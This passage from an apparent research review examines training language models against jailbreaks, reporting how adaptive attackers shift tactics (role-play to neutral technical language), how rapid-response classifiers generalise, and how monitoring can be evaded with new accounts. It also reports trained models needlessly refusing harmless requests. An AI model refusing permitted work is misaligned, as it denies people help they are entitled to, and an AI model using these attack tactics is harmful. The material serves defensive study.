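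*MAGIC* (2026) applies joint training to conversations of several turns. This is needed because joint training on single prompts was much less effective against conversational attacks in Liu and colleagues' experiments. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it lowered the success rate of the simpler iterative attack from 21.8% to 10.8%, but that of a conversational attack only from 76% to 66%.

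### When attackers change their first step

An attack can continue after the model refuses the first prompt. In the earlier example that matched the Fable 5 results, each of 600 requests had a 41% chance of succeeding at each step, so about 477 succeeded within three steps. If training made every first-step prompt fail but left later prompts as effective as before, about 391 would still succeed. To reduce that number further, the model would have to generalise from the first-step prompts it was trained on to the rewrites that follow them.

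Some attacks also produce few early successes to train on. Zhao and colleagues write that iterative attackers' naive first attempts "rarely succeed", and that refusals help these attackers strengthen their prompts. Even in Franco's study, first-step prompts worked on only 3% to 5% of requests.

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested how an attacker responds to a patch. Their attacker started from strategies in ten research papers, revised the ones that failed and trained on the ones that worked. It had eight tries at each of 100 requests, and the target was a model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks.

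| Stage | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| Attacker after its first training | 73% |
| Model retrained on the successful prompts | 4% |
| Attacker trained again | 9% |
| Model retrained again | 7% |

The attacker changed tactics but recovered little of its earlier success. Fictional scenarios and role-play fell from about a quarter of the successful strategies to under 5%, and neutral technical language became the most common strategy. The attacker had at most five rounds of revision before each retraining, and might have recovered more with more rounds.

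The retraining generalised much less well to an unrelated attack. That attack, which had supplied no training prompts, still succeeded on 96% of requests after the first retraining and 38% after the second. These figures come from a rule-based judge and may overstate the danger, because a language-model judge had rated most of these attacks as failures even against the original model.

Developers who use rapid patching assume that attackers will find something new, and try to shorten the time it works. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, simulated a company that sees one successful prompt from each of six attack strategies. They had a language model generate up to 1,000 variants of each strategy, aimed at different harmful goals, and used them to train a classifier that screens prompts.

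The patch cut the success rate of new prompts using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified strategies by a factor of more than 15. Without the generated variants, the average success rate over both kinds of test was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with them.

Peng and colleagues chose the modifications themselves, for example replacing one cipher with another. Someone who studied the patched classifier might find a better way around it. The patch also changed a filter rather than the model, so it is unclear whether refusal training would generalise equally well from a single example.

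### Losses elsewhere

Training on attack prompts can make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. After CHASE training, Llama refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts, but it refused more of the harmless requests in XSTest than before. The increase was especially large for requests involving fiction or role-play, which resemble the stories the attacker had learned to hide its requests in. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

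An increase in needless refusals may appear on one test but not on another. After Paulus and colleagues trained a Llama model, the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on WildJailbreak but rose from 84.4% to 88.0% on XSTest.

The share of harmless requests that a model answers after training also varies with details of the training. Liu and colleagues report that their Llama model still answered 93.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, while Paulus and colleagues, using the published code, got 72.8%. Liu and colleagues also tested a defence that trains against disturbances inside the model. It nearly eliminated harmful responses from Llama, but the model then answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 92.4%.

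The training can also weaken other abilities. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 75.4% to 68.5%, although the average over eleven general tests stayed at about 56%.

A model can become more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another, even on the same topic. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the number of child-safety requests on which tree search succeeded fell from 76 to 41, while the number on which persuasion succeeded rose from 1 to 34. Franco takes the drop for tree search as a sign that targeted repair works, but the study has no evidence that Anthropic trained on such attacks, and the attacking model had also changed. A developer who tested only tree search would have seen the risk nearly halve, although the combined total barely changed.

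### Making attackers send more attempts

Despite these limits, hardening the easiest requests would stop much casual misuse. If 1,000 people each made one attempt on a random request in the two-group example, about 26 would get a harmful answer before the retraining and one afterwards. The retrained model would still give a harmful answer after 1,000 attempts, but that doesn't affect people who try only once.

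More determined attackers would have to send more prompts, which gives a company more chances to notice them. OpenAI says its aim is to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly", not to eliminate them. Suppose that a service detects each failed attempt with probability q and then blocks the attacker for good. The chance that a request breaks first is

p / [p + (1 − p)q].

With q = 1%, an attacker breaks an easy request before detection 99% of the time, but a hard one only 9% of the time. These are the averages for the whole set of requests:

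| Failed attempts detected | No retraining | Easy requests made as hard as the rest | Hard p halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.6% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Good monitoring makes training against early-step attacks more valuable, because it stops most attackers before they can jailbreak the model on hard requests. It can also provide new prompts for the next round of training.

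Peng and colleagues point out that this approach works best when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do serious harm, or tries a jailbreak on minor requests before using it on dangerous ones. It works poorly when a single answer is enough. Attackers can also open new accounts, and nobody counts the attempts of someone running a downloaded model. Halving p for the hard requests would help far more against a person who can make thousands of attempts unnoticed than making the easy ones harder to jailbreak, unless that person trained the refusals away.
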